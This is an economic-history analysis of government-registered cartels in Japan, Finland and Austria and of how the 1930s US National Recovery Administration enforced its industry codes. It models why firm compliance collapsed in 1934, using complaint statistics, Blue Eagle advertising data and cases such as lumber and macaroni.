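Japan's 1931 law required firms in designated industries to report their agreements if more than half of the industry's businesses took part. Shinji Yoshino, the official who designed it, argued in parliament that registration and possible disclosure would deter abuse. Participants in the debate mentioned Norway's system. But Ohata and Kurosawa find that every cartel authorized under the law, except the one in cement, had been influential well before it passed. They judge that the law did little except strengthen these cartels' control over outsiders.

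After World War II, firms that wanted an exemption from Japan's cartel ban had to report what they planned. The American antitrust expert Corwin Edwards, who had advised on the postwar law, compared 11 countries in 1967 and found that Japan had the broadest reporting requirements. The information available to the Japan Fair Trade Commission (JFTC) and the public still varied a good deal with the legal route firms used to get an exemption.

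| Route | What officials received | JFTC's role | What rivals and customers could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recession and rationalization cartels | An application to the JFTC with details of the planned restrictions | Decided, and held hearings if outsiders complained | Often the reasons, products, restrictions, dates and names of the firms, through the Official Gazette or other media |
| Cartels under most other laws | An application to the ministry in charge, which reported it to the JFTC | Had to consent under two-thirds of the laws | Usually no legal duty to publish, but the press often reported the cartel |
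| Administrative guidance | No standard form, though firms gave MITI detailed information | Consulted beforehand, once it had recovered that right | Mainly what the press reported |

Publication let outside firms object before an agreement did them much harm. Those firms also learned that their competitors were about to restrict supply, and they could use this information to expand or raise their own prices. Members often wanted their agreements published too. Firms that asked MITI for guidance hoped that news of a joint cut would steady the market. They supplied comprehensive figures partly because they wanted the ministry's help against outsiders and its protection from the JFTC.

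Ohata and Kurosawa conclude that the ministries and the JFTC could gather all the relevant information on legally authorized cartels. This seems too strong, because their own list of exempting laws omits laws that did not require ministries to report to or consult the JFTC. They left these out because the JFTC does not seem to have had information on the cartels formed under them. Officials also could not assume that an application was complete. A firm that left out a term took a legal risk, because the exemption covered only the conduct that officials had authorized, but it faced consequences only if someone discovered the omission.

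Surviving registers are valuable to researchers because secret cartels rarely leave complete contracts. Hyytinen, Steen and Toivanen, in *Anatomy of Cartel Contracts*, studied 18 types of clause in the contracts of 109 legal manufacturing cartels in Finland. Only a third of the clauses were about raising profits. The others were about keeping the cartel together by giving members a reason to comply, organizing how it ran and handling outside threats.

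Finnish cartels usually relied on one of three main ways to raise profits. Large cartels agreed on prices, cartels in uniform goods divided up the market, and small cartels had each member specialize in different products. The choice affects what members must monitor. If each firm has its own territory, a single delivery in the wrong place reveals a breach, whereas members of a price-fixing cartel must watch for every hidden discount. The Finnish state allowed these agreements but left firms to police them, so the clauses show what members thought necessary when they could put everything in writing but could not count on the state to punish breaches.

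Austrian firms combined methods more often. More than half of Austria's registered cartels used more than one method, and about a third set rules on both prices and payment terms, which removes one of the usual ways to give a rebate. Quota cartels commonly provided for members to exchange information and compensate one another, as one would expect from Stigler's theory.

Registers avoid the bias that arises in studies of prosecuted cartels because prosecutors select the cases. But they are biased in another way, because firms chose which agreements to make and report, knowing that officials would read them. The contracts also contain no evidence of how often members cheated or whether prices rose.

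### When the same data help firms collude

A firm's competitors can use most of the information that officials need. Genesove and Mullin (2001), in *Rules, Communication and Collusion*, studied detailed notes from the weekly meetings of the Sugar Institute, a cartel of American sugar refiners. The Institute standardized the way refiners did business but did not fix prices or output. Standardization made price cuts easier to see, and prices rose.

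The US government faced this problem as a buyer. Time magazine reported that companies bidding to supply it with cement, steel and other goods repeatedly offered prices identical to the penny. The bidders explained that they had filed their prices where every competitor could read them, and that the rule, which made secret discounts harder, also made it illegal to undercut one another.

The government made the first exception to the filed-price rule for its own purchases. An order described in a National Recovery Administration publication let firms bid below their filed prices on government work if they filed a copy of the bid as soon as officials opened the bids. Firms had to keep charging private customers the filed prices. Rivals could still find out who had undercut them, but only after the government had received the lower bids.

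The National Recovery Administration had doubts about advance notice too. On February 1, 1934, it approved a code but suspended the waiting period between the filing of a new price and the date the price took effect. It approved at least one other code on the same terms. Without a waiting period, the cement maker that files a price of $11 still reveals its cut, but it can win some orders before the other nine respond.

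Officials can help firms coordinate even when they collect no information from them. In 1975 MITI began publishing quarterly demand forecasts for particular products and encouraging firms to cut production voluntarily. Each firm could then plan its cut from the same forecast and guess that its rivals were doing so too. Ohata and Kurosawa note that this could easily lead to concerted action or implicit cartels, and the JFTC stepped up its surveillance of the industries involved. The published concrete prices in Denmark had a similar effect without any encouragement from officials.

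FTC (2001), a paper that the United States prepared for the OECD, points out that price transparency can increase competition when it helps buyers search and compare products, or makes it easier for new firms to enter. The American agencies therefore judge such cases one by one. The effect depends largely on whether buyers or rivals can act on the figures first. In a system for construction bids that Kern considered legal, contractors send their bids to a common repository only after they have submitted them to the customer. Rivals therefore learn each bid too late to match it on that job, though they may remember it when they bid for the next one.

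## How the National Recovery Administration handled complaints and penalties

Filed prices and monthly returns could expose a cheating firm, but for its first four months the NRA had no division to punish violators. Labor Secretary Frances Perkins recalled in an oral history at Columbia University that General Hugh Johnson, who ran the agency, "got into trouble" and asked her to find someone to head a compliance system. She brought in William H. Davis, a New York patent lawyer. The NRA created the Compliance Division in October 1933. According to Taylor and Klein, it had 54 state and branch offices and about 1,400 staff.

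### One complaint, from the mill to the courts

A stocking-mill knitter who earned 30 cents an hour under a code that set a minimum of 40 could write to the nearest compliance office, and a rival mill could write there about a secret discount. The office had one director for labor complaints and another for trade practices such as pricing. According to SNAC, an online catalogue of archives, the office sent the accused firm a form letter with the specifics of the complaint. In principle officials never revealed who had complained, but the owner of a small workshop might be able to guess from the specifics.

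A field officer then investigated and, if the complaint seemed justified, tried to persuade the mill to raise the wage. If the mill kept underpaying, the local compliance director invited the owner to discuss the case. Both officials could explain the rules and threaten further action, but Taylor and Klein note that they had little real authority. Some communities also had local compliance boards. SNAC's *Alphabetical Subject Files Relating to Local Compliance Boards* shows that these boards handled complaints and requests for exemption, and settled some cases themselves.

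An owner who still refused could expect his file to go to Washington. By then it might hold the original complaint, the field office's analysis, the local board's recommendation and letters to the industry's code authority, according to SNAC's *Closed Case Files*. Only the National Compliance Director could impose a formal sanction, and only after a closed hearing where the owner could contest the evidence. Before imposing any penalty on an owner found in violation, officials invited him to sign a certificate promising to comply in future.

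If an owner still did not comply, a telegram from Johnson's office ordered him to stop displaying the Blue Eagle and hand all his NRA insignia to the local postmaster. The NRA could impose no further penalty on its own authority, but its Litigation Division reviewed the case and could refer it to the Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission, which could seek fines and imprisonment. An owner could halt the process at almost any stage by promising to obey, and he could break that promise with little risk unless someone checked on him or complained again.

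The final penalties were heavy on paper. At the maximum fine of $500 a day, 30 days of underpayment could cost $15,000. The jail term of up to six months may have applied to fewer violations, because the clause that Taylor and Klein quote punishes violations of "any such rule or regulation," which could mean the president's regulations rather than ordinary code terms. Few business owners went to prison.

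Officials required a firm that had underpaid its workers to make up the lost wages, usually as back pay, before they treated it as compliant. If a mill underpaid 20 knitters by 10 cents an hour for 40 hours a week, it saved $80 a week, or $800 over ten weeks. It had to repay the $800 only if officials caught it. Back pay compensated the workers, but without a fine it left the owner no worse off than if he had obeyed from the start. A firm that cut prices had no wages to repay. A cement maker that won customers with a secret discount could promise to stop and keep the profit it had already made.

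### How few cases went beyond the local office

Taylor and Klein take the following counts from a 1937 government report. The counts cover the period until the codes ended in May 1935, and the percentages are calculated from them.

| Stage | Number | Share of all complaints | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints processed by state and branch offices | 155,102 | 100% | |
| Referred to the National Compliance Board in Washington | 7,136 | 4.6% | 4.6% |
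| Referred to the Litigation Division | 2,064 | 1.3% | 28.9% |
| Reached the courts | 564 | 0.36% | 27.3% |

About one complaint in 275 reached a court, and many of those cases were still pending when the codes ended. State offices judged another 88,872 complaints (57 percent of the total) valid but handled them locally through explanation and threats. Taylor and Klein do not say what happened to the remaining 59,000 or so, which presumably included complaints that officials rejected.

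Few cases may reach court even when enforcement is strong, because owners who expect to lose settle early. But the counts don't distinguish a mill that raised its wages from one whose owner only said he would, and they leave out violations that nobody reported. The division handled about 110 complaints per employee, so careful follow-up was unlikely.

Perkins recalled in the same oral history at Columbia University that Davis also wrote the NRA's final report. If she meant the 1937 report, Davis helped write the official account of the compliance work he had run.

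### What the code authorities did themselves

Industries did much of the monitoring themselves. The National Archives' *Records of the National Recovery Administration [NRA]* reports 757 code authorities, each with industry-selected members and one or two nonvoting government representatives. They helped the NRA enforce the codes, collected statistics, worked on standard cost accounting and recommended ways to stabilize prices. A code authority could question a firm and report it to the compliance office, but only officials in Washington could take away its Blue Eagle, and only the courts could fine it.

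Code authorities charged firms for this work, and some firms refused to pay. The files of the NRA's Contributions Section include letters from firms protesting the assessments and correspondence about those that had fallen behind on payments. A firm that resented the code could therefore weaken its enforcement by withholding dues.

Southern pine is an example of what an industry could do without the government. Some mills gave hidden discounts through "grade sweetening," shipping better lumber than the customer had ordered at the price of the lower grade. Under Lumber Code Authority rules, all southern pine would eventually have to carry a stamp showing its grade. The Southern Pine Inspection Bureau's *Lumber Grade Marking History* reports that the Southern Pine Association licensed a mill to use its stamp only if the mill employed a grader who had averaged at least 95 percent on three tests.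 Once every board carried a stamp, anyone could detect the discount by comparing a delivery with its invoice.

But the association was also responsible for about 10,000 producers, seven for every employee of the NRA's whole Compliance Division. Critics also objected to the arrangement on principle. The index to the Senate Finance Committee's 1935 hearings, *Investigation of National Recovery Administration*, lists the argument that private bodies should not exercise any public authority under the Act. It also lists a Brookings Institution study that called the code laws and the agencies behind them "seriously defective."

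### The Blue Eagle as a penalty

Johnson did not expect to need the courts much. "To take away the Blue Eagle is more severe than any puny fine," he said in September 1933. He planned for customers to punish violators. Shoppers signed a pledge to buy from NRA members and often received a lapel pin in return. Time's *Hot Applications* reported Johnson's warning to violators that losing the emblem would be "a sentence of economic death." It also reported that organizers were recruiting 15,000 women as NRA crusaders to "ferret out drones."

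A firm could lose its Blue Eagle emblem for buying from suppliers that did not comply, so a manufacturer without the emblem risked losing wholesalers and shops as well as the public. The men's clothing code also required a Blue Eagle label on every garment, and a maker in substantial violation could lose the right to the labels after a hearing. Shops could then tell from the label whether they were allowed to stock a garment.

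The first removal to make national headlines came on October 11, 1933, when Theodore Rahutis, who ran a restaurant in Gary, Indiana, received a telegram ordering him to give up the emblem for breaking the wage and hour rules. Taylor and Klein quote his reply that he would take immediate steps to regain his status. Soon afterwards, Time reported, President Roosevelt ordered a $500 fine, six months in jail or both for anyone who falsely claimed to be obeying a code or the general wage agreement that firms signed while they waited for one. Without this rule, a firm that had lost the emblem could have put another one in its window.

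A restaurant owner had good reason to worry about losing his Blue Eagle, because his customers could easily eat next door. The threat was weaker where neighboring restaurants had no Blue Eagle either. In Chambersburg, Pennsylvania, 85 percent of the restaurants voluntarily gave up their emblems on November 27, 1933, saying that the restaurant code was ruining them. Customers who wanted to boycott them all would have had to eat at home or at one of the few restaurants that still had the emblem.

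The Ford Motor Company was a much larger target. The automobile code became law on August 26, 1933, and its terms were mandatory, but Henry Ford refused to sign it. On August 31 Tennessee's purchasing agent announced that the state would buy no Ford products until the company signed and obeyed the code. The governors of Pennsylvania and Maine announced boycotts the next day. Many other state and local governments followed, as did federal agencies. Newspapers treated Ford as a traitor, and the Louisville *Courier-Journal* accused him of "astonishing stupidity."

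Ford never signed. Taylor and Klein use the case to illustrate what a boycott might cost, but they give no figures for Ford's lost sales, so it is hard to know whether the boycott hurt the company. Public buyers had an advantage in the boycott because they could act within days, place large orders and answer publicly for what they bought. Private shoppers, like members of a cartel, were tempted to let others make the sacrifice. The campaign asked them to buy under the Blue Eagle even when it cost more, and each could save money at a cheaper shop. The 1937 report concluded that as public interest faded, losing the emblem became "a penalty of little consequence."

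Taylor later reached a similar judgment in *Deconstructing the Monolith*, a book on the Act. According to Galambos (2019), in *Book Reviews*, Taylor found that symbols and speeches were no substitute for tough legal authority.

### Why officials avoided the courts

The NRA had the legal authority to penalize code violations but hesitated to use it. Its head, Hugh Johnson, strongly disliked litigation, and its lawyers feared that judges would strike down the National Industrial Recovery Act. A small firm that lost a test case might owe a few hundred dollars, while a loss for the NRA could encourage firms everywhere to ignore their codes.

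In district court cases decided on constitutional grounds, 80 percent of Democratic judges ruled for the NRA and 71 percent of Republican judges ruled against it, according to figures from the historian Peter Irons that Taylor and Klein cite. Compliance officers therefore tried to bring cases before judges they expected to be friendly. This improved their chances, but it also made a firm's risk of punishment depend partly on which judge sat in its district.

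Officials also tried to make a few cases look like many. On February 28, 1934, Cornelia Bryce Pinchot, the wife of Pennsylvania's governor, charged that Blue Eagles were "adorning sweat shops" in hundreds of the state's towns. The next day the NRA publicly called for 12 large firms to lose their Blue Eagles. It referred ten of the cases to the Justice Department and one to the Federal Trade Commission. In a memo of April 9, the NRA lawyer Blackwell Smith set out a strategy of "threats" and "tricks" against well-known local chiselers, which he called "Machiavellian." Taylor and Klein call it "smoke and mirrors" because action on that scale was exceptional.

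Johnson's dislike of lawsuits can't explain the whole period. A board replaced him as head of the NRA on September 27, 1934, according to the National Archives, and the codes remained in force for another eight months. According to the 1937 report, the agency came to rely more on the courts as persuasion lost its effect. But the constitutional doubts were as serious as before, and by then many firms had watched others break the rules for months.

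### Lincoln and Lowell

The entire compliance board of Lincoln, Nebraska, which handled local complaints, resigned on December 2, 1933. It had sent several cases to Washington for removal of the Blue Eagle and legal action, and its members complained that "there has been nothing done." They estimated that only 30 percent of the city's firms were obeying their codes, although almost all displayed the emblem. If they were right, shoppers could learn almost nothing from the emblem about how a firm treated its workers.

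The board of Lowell, Massachusetts, resigned a few days later. In its letter, the board said it had repeatedly asked Washington for help that never came, which it called "annoying and embarrassing." Both boards had taken on their neighbors' disputes, but all they could do for people who complained was write to Washington again.

The Compliance Division was only about two months old at the time, so some of the delay may have been ordinary confusion in a new office. The 30 percent figure is also an estimate by people angry with the NRA. But Taylor and Klein point out that both resignations made national news, so firms far from Lincoln and Lowell could read that Washington was not acting on complaints.

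### The lumber code

Lumbermen had wanted something like the codes for years. Compton, the Lumber Code Authority's counselor, wrote in *Putting a Code to Work* that the Act came to the industry as "the fulfillment of a prayer." David T. Mason, the Authority's executive officer, had become manager of the Western Pine Association in 1931 and helped write the code, according to the Oregon Encyclopedia's *David T. Mason*.

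Mason recalled in 1935 that most of the industry had obeyed for many months, mainly because firms feared the consequences of disobeying. Time similarly reported that a hardwood lumber association of 5,800 members, which had production controls and fixed minimum prices, saw surprisingly little chiseling for nearly a year. According to Mason, a few violators then went unpunished, grew "more brazen and outspoken" and encouraged their neighbors to violate the code too. By June 1934 the code was virtually ineffective. The Justice Department eventually prosecuted a few violators, but Mason thought it should have done so at the start.

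NRA officials blamed the lumber industry. *Failure NRA to Aid in Lumber Code Enforcement*, a trade-press report of February 1935, describes a hearing at which Blackwell Smith told Mason that lumbermen had let surplus stocks build up by setting production quotas too high and had not followed the code's formula for minimum prices. Leon Henderson, the NRA's head of research, said the lumbermen had set prices too high. Mason conceded that demand had fallen short of expectations and that the industry had followed the formula in spirit, if not to the letter. But he denied that prices were unreasonable, since the minimums in force from July 20 to December 22, 1934, averaged about 80 percent of 1926 prices.

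That comparison does not settle much, because 1926 was a boom year and four-fifths of a boom price could still be more than builders would pay in 1934. Each side also had an interest in blaming the other, and both may have been right. A mill owner whose unsold lumber is piling up has a strong reason to undercut a minimum price set well above the mill's costs. Prompt prosecution might have held such a price for a while, but the NRA would have had to prosecute many more firms than if the price had been lower.

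The lumber code authority also brought a violation by the Wm. E. Belcher Company of Centerville, Alabama, to court to test whether the Act was constitutional. The case went on appeal from a federal court in Alabama to the Supreme Court, but according to SPIB, the justices never heard it.

### The Schechter decision

The case that the Supreme Court did decide involved the Schechter firm, a poultry business in Brooklyn. A jury convicted the firm of violating the Live Poultry Code. The printed record of the trial and appeal, whose table of contents appears on Lone Dissent, an archive of court documents, runs to more than 1,600 pages. The National Recovery Administration had 155,000 complaints and could not have fought many cases on that scale.

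On May 27, 1935, the Supreme Court struck down the code system. DocsTeach's *NRA Blue Eagle*, a National Archives teaching page, gives two grounds: Congress had handed over its power to make laws, and the federal government had tried to regulate commerce outside its authority. The Constitution lets Congress regulate trade between states but not business within a single state. Johnson had dismissed this distinction in 1933, saying the Blue Eagle "can't see a State line," when a Baltimore utility claimed that the NRA had no power over it because it did no business outside Maryland.

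The codes' legal basis was due to expire on June 16 in any case, although many business owners and officials had expected Congress to renew it. Congress instead extended what was left of the Act's industrial provisions until April 1936. The NRA spent its last months promoting voluntary cooperation and producing economic studies, until Roosevelt abolished it at the end of 1935. The government dropped the code cases still pending in the courts. As a result, an owner who had given his workers their back pay in 1934 ended up paying more than one who had refused every request and was still awaiting trial.

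## Why compliance with the NRA codes collapsed in 1934

Many firms had stopped obeying their codes about a year before the Supreme Court struck the codes down. Complaints about pricing and other trade practices jumped in April and May 1934, although the maximum fine and jail term had not changed since the Act passed. Taylor and Klein argue that firms obeyed at first because they greatly overestimated the risk of punishment, and cheated once they saw how small it was.

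### What a firm had to weigh

Cheating on a code could win a firm customers and save it the cost of complying, which consisted mainly of higher wages. This cost was considerable, since average pay rose from 35 cents an hour in June 1933 to 43 cents a year later. Against these gains the firm had to set the risk of losing the Blue Eagle and the risk of a fine or prison. In Taylor and Klein's model, it complies if

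θ₁B + θ₂F ≥ (D − K) + γ

The table defines each symbol and gives it an invented value for one of the ten cement makers in the earlier example, assuming that code wages add $1 to the cost of a ton.

| Symbol | Meaning | Cement maker |
|---|---|---|
| K | Profit of a firm that keeps to the agreement, before the cost of complying | $400 |
| D | Profit of a firm that cheats while the others comply | $600 |
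| γ | Cost of complying | $100 |
| B | Profit the firm thinks it would lose without the Blue Eagle | $1,000 |
| θ₁ | The firm's estimate of the chance that cheating will cost it the emblem | 0.25 |
| F | Cost to the firm of a fine or prison sentence | $500 |
| θ₂ | The firm's estimate of the chance of that fine or sentence | 0.10 |

Both sides come to $300, so the maker has just enough reason to comply. If it lowers its estimate of the chance of losing the emblem from 25 to 20 percent, the left side falls to $250 and cheating becomes profitable, even though the law and the market have not changed.

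Firms make this decision again and again, so the repeated version of the model adds δ, the weight that a firm puts on the next period's profit. Taylor and Klein first assume that a single act of cheating ends the agreement. From the next period on, every firm earns the competitive profit C, and the cheat also faces the expected penalty P = θ₁B + θ₂F in each period. A loyal firm earns K − γ in every period, which is worth (K − γ)/(1 − δ) in total. Loyalty therefore pays if

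(K − γ)/(1 − δ) ≥ D + (C − P) × δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives

K − γ ≥ (1 − δ)D + δ(C − P)

and collecting the terms in δ gives

δ ≥ (D − K + γ) / (D − C + P)

A higher expected penalty lowers the patience that firms need to keep the agreement, and a higher cost of complying raises it.

Without a government, P and γ are both zero and only the market matters. Taylor and Klein's appendix gives the profits for a simple market in which identical firms choose how much to produce and the price falls in a straight line as total output rises. With those profits, the condition for n firms becomes

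δ ≥ (n + 1)² / (n² + 6n + 1)

Suppose that all the firms together earn $720 a week when they collude.

| | 2 firms | 10 firms |
|---|---|---|
| Loyal firm's profit, K | $360 | $72 |
| Cheat's profit, D | $405 | $218 |
| Each firm's profit after the agreement ends, C | $320 | $24 |
| Lowest δ that sustains collusion | 0.53 | 0.75 |

A firm that cheats earns only 12.5 percent more than it would by keeping to the agreement if there are two firms, but three times as much if there are ten. Levenstein and Suslow's standard condition gave thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9 for the same numbers of firms because it assumes that the cheating firm takes the whole market once and that no firm earns anything afterwards.

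A code could make a cartel less stable than it would have been without the government. If δ₀ is the threshold without the government, a code lowers the threshold only if γ is less than δ₀ × P. Expected penalties must therefore exceed $1.89 for each dollar of extra wages in the two-firm market, and $1.33 in the ten-firm market. Once firms stopped expecting penalties, a code that raised wages gave them more reason to cheat than an ordinary cartel would have.

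Taylor and Klein doubt that one violation would really have ended an agreement, partly because a firm that retaliated by cutting its own price would have broken the code too. If rivals leave punishment to the government, a cheat keeps earning D, less the expected penalty, and the condition becomes

δ ≥ (D − K + γ) / P

Compliance then depends entirely on whether the penalties that firms expect are large enough to outweigh what they gain by cheating.

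Firms that complied with the codes could profit from a rival's punishment, which Taylor and Klein call the "good-patriot" effect. If one of ten cement makers loses its NRA emblem, and $1,000 of its business is split equally among the other nine, each gains about $111 in business. This gives them a reason to advertise their own compliance instead of matching the violator's price. But the reward disappears if customers stop caring about the emblem.

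### An employer who underpays five workers

Whether breaking a code was profitable depended heavily on the expected risk of being fined. For example, an employer who paid five workers 30 cents an hour instead of the required 40, for a 40-hour week, would save $20 a week, or $400 over 20 weeks (100 working days). The law allowed a fine of $500 for each day, so he could in theory owe $50,000.

| Chance of the full fine | Expected fine | Saving from underpaying |
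|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10, as the employer believes | $5,000 | $400 |
| 564 in 155,102, the rate at which complaints reached court | $182 | $400 |

On average, underpaying would lose him money at the first rate and gain him $218 at the second. He would break even at a chance of 1 in 125.

The second rate only roughly measures the real risk. Many violations never led to a complaint, some complaints were unfounded, and many of the 564 cases never reached a verdict, so an underpaying employer's chance of a fine may well have been even lower. But the calculation leaves out prison and any back pay.

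It also leaves out the Blue Eagle emblem. If the employer thinks he has a 5 percent chance of losing the emblem, and that losing it would cost him $5,000 in profit, his expected loss rises by $250. Added to the $182, this is enough to make him comply. If he later decides his customers no longer look for the emblem, he will underpay, no matter how many inspectors the NRA has.

### The fading of the Blue Eagle

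At first, businesses were eager to get the emblem. Taylor's *Buy Now! Buy Here!* reports that 10,000 telegrams of support reached the White House the day after President Roosevelt announced the general wage agreement. Some New York shopkeepers fell outside the rules because they had no employees, but they wanted the emblem anyway because they feared a boycott. Johnson later claimed that 96 percent of commercial and industrial firms had signed up by November 1933.

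Taylor points out that compliance depended more on how business owners expected customers to react than on what customers actually did. Owners who wrongly believed that shoppers would desert them if they lost the emblem would still comply. Compliance can therefore drop either because firms think the emblem is worthless or because they doubt that anyone will take it away.

Taylor and Klein used newspaper advertisements to measure what firms thought. Firms in good standing could choose whether to print the Blue Eagle in their advertisements. The researchers counted how many of the first 25 advertisements in each of eight daily newspapers displayed it, a sample of 200 for every Thursday from August 3, 1933, to June 6, 1935. The share reached 44 percent in September and October 1933, fell to about 22 percent by January 1934 and was about 5 percent from January 1935 until the codes ended.

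Between October and December 1933 the share fell in all eight papers, from 44 to 14 percent in the *Lansing State Journal* but only from 57 to 56 percent in the *Chicago Tribune*. A smaller wave of disappearances came in late May and June 1934, around the time a review board under the lawyer Clarence Darrow reported that the NRA had supported monopolies at the expense of small businesses.

A change in which firms advertised could have produced the same decline, so Taylor and Klein also followed individual firms. Moore's, a retailer, used the emblem in the *San Francisco Examiner* until February 8, 1934, and Fanny Farmer Candies used it in the *Christian Science Monitor* until March 29. Taylor and Klein tracked seven companies in the *Monitor*, and five of them removed the emblem from an advertisement they were already running. A firm that deletes the emblem from an existing design has probably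 decided that it isn't worth the space, whereas a new design may omit it for many reasons.

### Whether the emblem held the codes together

When fewer advertisements carried the emblem, the NRA's field offices received more complaints about trade practices. Taylor and Klein report a correlation of −0.608 between the two series from November 1933 to January 1935, significant at the 5 percent level. They treat complaints as a measure of cheating. This is reasonable but imperfect, because the number of complaints also depends on whether people think complaining is worthwhile, and they may stop if the NRA ignores them.

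Taylor and Klein also added the share of advertisements with the Blue Eagle emblem to their monthly regressions, which covered output in 66 industries and wages in 30 of them. In months when the emblem was more common, output grew more slowly, as it would under a working cartel, and real hourly earnings grew faster.

| Share of advertisements with the emblem | Change in monthly output growth | Change in monthly growth of real hourly earnings |
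|---|---|---|
| 44 percent (peak) | −4.3 percentage points | +1.1 percentage points |
| 22 percent (January 1934) | −1.5 | +0.3 |
| 5 percent (January 1935) | +0.7 | −0.2 |

If these estimates measure cause and effect, the codes restricted output severely in autumn 1933 and no longer restricted it a year later. But Taylor and Klein warn that firms may have dropped the emblem because the cartels were already collapsing. They had too few months of data to reliably test which change came first.

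The regressions also cannot distinguish the emblem's effect from that of anything else that was strong in autumn 1933 and faded during 1934. The output regression has 8,372 observations, but the emblem's share is a single national figure for each month, and it varied over only about two years.

The order of events gives some support to Taylor and Klein. The emblem began to disappear in November 1933, about five months before the jump in complaints, which is hard to explain if firms dropped the emblem only after the cartels had failed. The evidence isn't conclusive because the complaint series also begins in November 1933 and excludes wage complaints. According to Taylor, hundreds of complaints had already reached the NRA's New York committee by August 11, 1933, though 148,813 firms in the city had signed the wage agreement by then.

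Studies that average over the whole life of the codes cannot detect a collapse halfway through. In *Cartels or Fair Competition?* (1999), Taylor compared the 24 months of the Act with the surrounding years and found no significant effect on durable-goods output or on prices. Codes that worked for some months and then failed could easily produce this result. In *Cementing the case for collusion under the National Recovery Administration* (2013), Chicu, Vickers and Ziebarth tested for collusion among cement plants using plant records from 1929, 1931, 1933 and 1935. Records collected two years apart cannot show whether a cartel broke down in a particular spring.

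### How firms learned that cheating was safe

In summer 1933 no firm could know how strictly the NRA would enforce the codes, and owners presumably made different guesses. Taylor and Klein suggest that those who expected the least punishment cheated first. When they went unpunished, others came to expect less punishment and some of them cheated too, which gave the remaining firms more evidence that enforcement was weak. According to its executive officer, the lumber industry followed this sequence closely.

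Owners did not need many examples to learn that violators were unlikely to be punished. Suppose an owner believes that each violator has a 1-in-10 chance of punishment. If he is right, the chance that 50 violators will all escape is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 1 in 200. An owner who knows of 50 firms that have cheated for months without penalty should therefore lower his estimate. But this would take some time to learn, because a violator who has gone unpunished for two weeks may still be waiting for a hearing. Such delays could explain why many firms obeyed through the autumn and why the collapse came months after the first violations.

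Taylor and Klein conclude that the expected risk of punishment fell while the real risk stayed about the same. The second part is less certain, because the complaint and court figures they cite are totals for the whole period. The real risk to each violator may also have fallen as cheating spread. If an office can pursue five cases a month, each of ten violators has a 50 percent chance of facing action that month, but each of 500 has only a 1 percent chance. In that case, the owners' expectation of strict enforcement in 1933 was partly self-fulfilling, because it kept violations rare enough that the NRA could in principle have pursued most of them. Early, visible punishment would then have done much more to sustain compliance than the same number of prosecutions a year later.

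The government's 1937 report on the NRA supports the idea that cheating spread by example. It concluded that compliance tended to break down in industries and areas where an alleged violator could continue "with impunity." Taylor and Klein suggest mapping violations to see whether they spread outward from the first unpunished cases, but they did not do so.

### Differences in cost and the macaroni code

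In *Failed Cooperation in Heterogeneous Industries Under the National Recovery Administration*, Alexander (1997) blames much of the compliance crisis on cost differences between firms. She argues that progressives at the NRA let majorities of small, high-cost firms impose codes on industries that also contained efficient producers. The small firms wrote strict rules because they wrongly believed the government would enforce them.

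A minimum price protects small, high-cost plants but constrains large, low-cost ones. Suppose a code sets a minimum of $1.20 for a case of macaroni, and a case costs a small plant $1.10 to make and a large plant $0.80. The small plant needs the minimum to survive. The large plant could charge $1.05 and still earn 25 cents a case, and the small plant could not match that price without losing money. The threat of retaliation, which helps hold an ordinary cartel together, is therefore weak, and the small plants depend on the government to enforce the minimum.

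Macaroni makers got their code in January 1934. According to Taylor and Klein, who draw on Alexander's study, the head of the code, G. G. Hoskins, spent the rest of the year pleading with officials to prosecute large firms allegedly breaking its price rules. NRA departments gave conflicting opinions on whether those rules were legal. In January 1935 Hoskins wrote that most members no longer trusted the assurances that the code was enforceable.

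These violations may not have restored full competition. *Did the National Industrial Recovery Act Foster Collusion?* found several signs of increased collusion in the same industry. Hoskins also had reason to describe the violations as serious, since he wanted officials to act.

Alexander also compared industries, using the change in average plant size between 1929 and 1933 as a stand-in for differences in cost. Profits did worse under the codes in industries where this measure was higher. According to Taylor and Klein, she called the test "very rough." A change in plant size could reflect many other things, such as how badly the Depression had hit an industry.

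Firms with different costs had reasons to break different rules. An efficient firm gained most by undercutting a minimum price, as in the macaroni industry. A firm that relied heavily on cheap labor gained more by underpaying workers, because the wage rules raised its costs more. An industry with both kinds of firm could therefore have both kinds of cheating at once.

Cost differences help explain why some codes failed more completely than others, but they cannot alone explain why compliance collapsed in 1934, because the efficient macaroni plants were already efficient in 1933. In Alexander's account, low-cost firms came to realize they could ignore the rules. Her explanation therefore complements Taylor and Klein's, since cost differences determine which firms want to cheat, and those firms act once they believe enforcement is weak.

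### Explanations that fit the timing less well

The number of firms also varies much more between industries than from one season to the next. In the simple market above, going from two firms to ten raises the required patience from 0.53 to 0.75, so codes should have been harder to sustain in crowded industries throughout the code period. Alexander's earlier study of concentration fits this prediction, although Krepps disputes her results. New firms could have weakened an industry's code in 1934, but entry would explain a general crisis only if it had surged in many industries at once.

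Demand can change quickly enough to explain the timing. Taylor and Klein state that a firm gains less by cheating when demand rises, which would mean that economic recovery helped the codes. Their own formula implies the opposite. Without compliance costs, the gain from cheating is

D − K = (n − 1)²(a − c)² / (16n²b)

where a is the highest price any buyer would pay, c is the cost of making one unit, and b is how much the price falls with each extra unit sold. When demand rises, a rises, and so does the gain. The maximum daily fine stayed at $500, so recovery would have made it less of a deterrent. But the lumber code collapsed when demand was weaker than the industry had expected, so growing demand cannot be the general explanation.

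Interest rates moved in the wrong direction to explain the collapse. When rates are higher, firms put less weight on future cartel profits and are quicker to cheat. Taylor and Klein report that rates fell slightly, from 4.72 percent in July 1933 to 4.36 percent in April 1934, while prices rose by about 7 percent, so firms should have become slightly less inclined to cheat.

Some employers may have lost faith in the theory that better-paid workers would buy more. An employer had little reason to cheat on pay if he thought his own wage increases would bring him more customers. But if he believed only that higher wages helped business in general, he could save money by leaving the increases to other firms.

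Taylor and Klein cite evidence that some business owners and policymakers gave up this belief as the Depression continued through the 1930s. That change was too gradual to explain a sudden crisis in spring 1934. It also explains underpayment better than secret discounts, but the complaints that jumped that spring were about trade practices. The belief may have had more influence on which employers kept paying code wages after they stopped following the other rules.

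Doubts about whether the law was constitutional had existed from the beginning, and they led the NRA's lawyers to avoid many cases. These doubts affected compliance through θ₂, the expected chance of a fine or prison sentence, so they are part of the explanation based on beliefs rather than an alternative to it. They help explain why officials hesitated. Firms may have noticed the hesitation before they thought much about the Constitution, as the macaroni makers apparently did. The Act's expiry date in June 1935 does not explain the timing well, because firms that expected the codes to lapse would have had the strongest reason to cheat in the final months, a year after the crisis.

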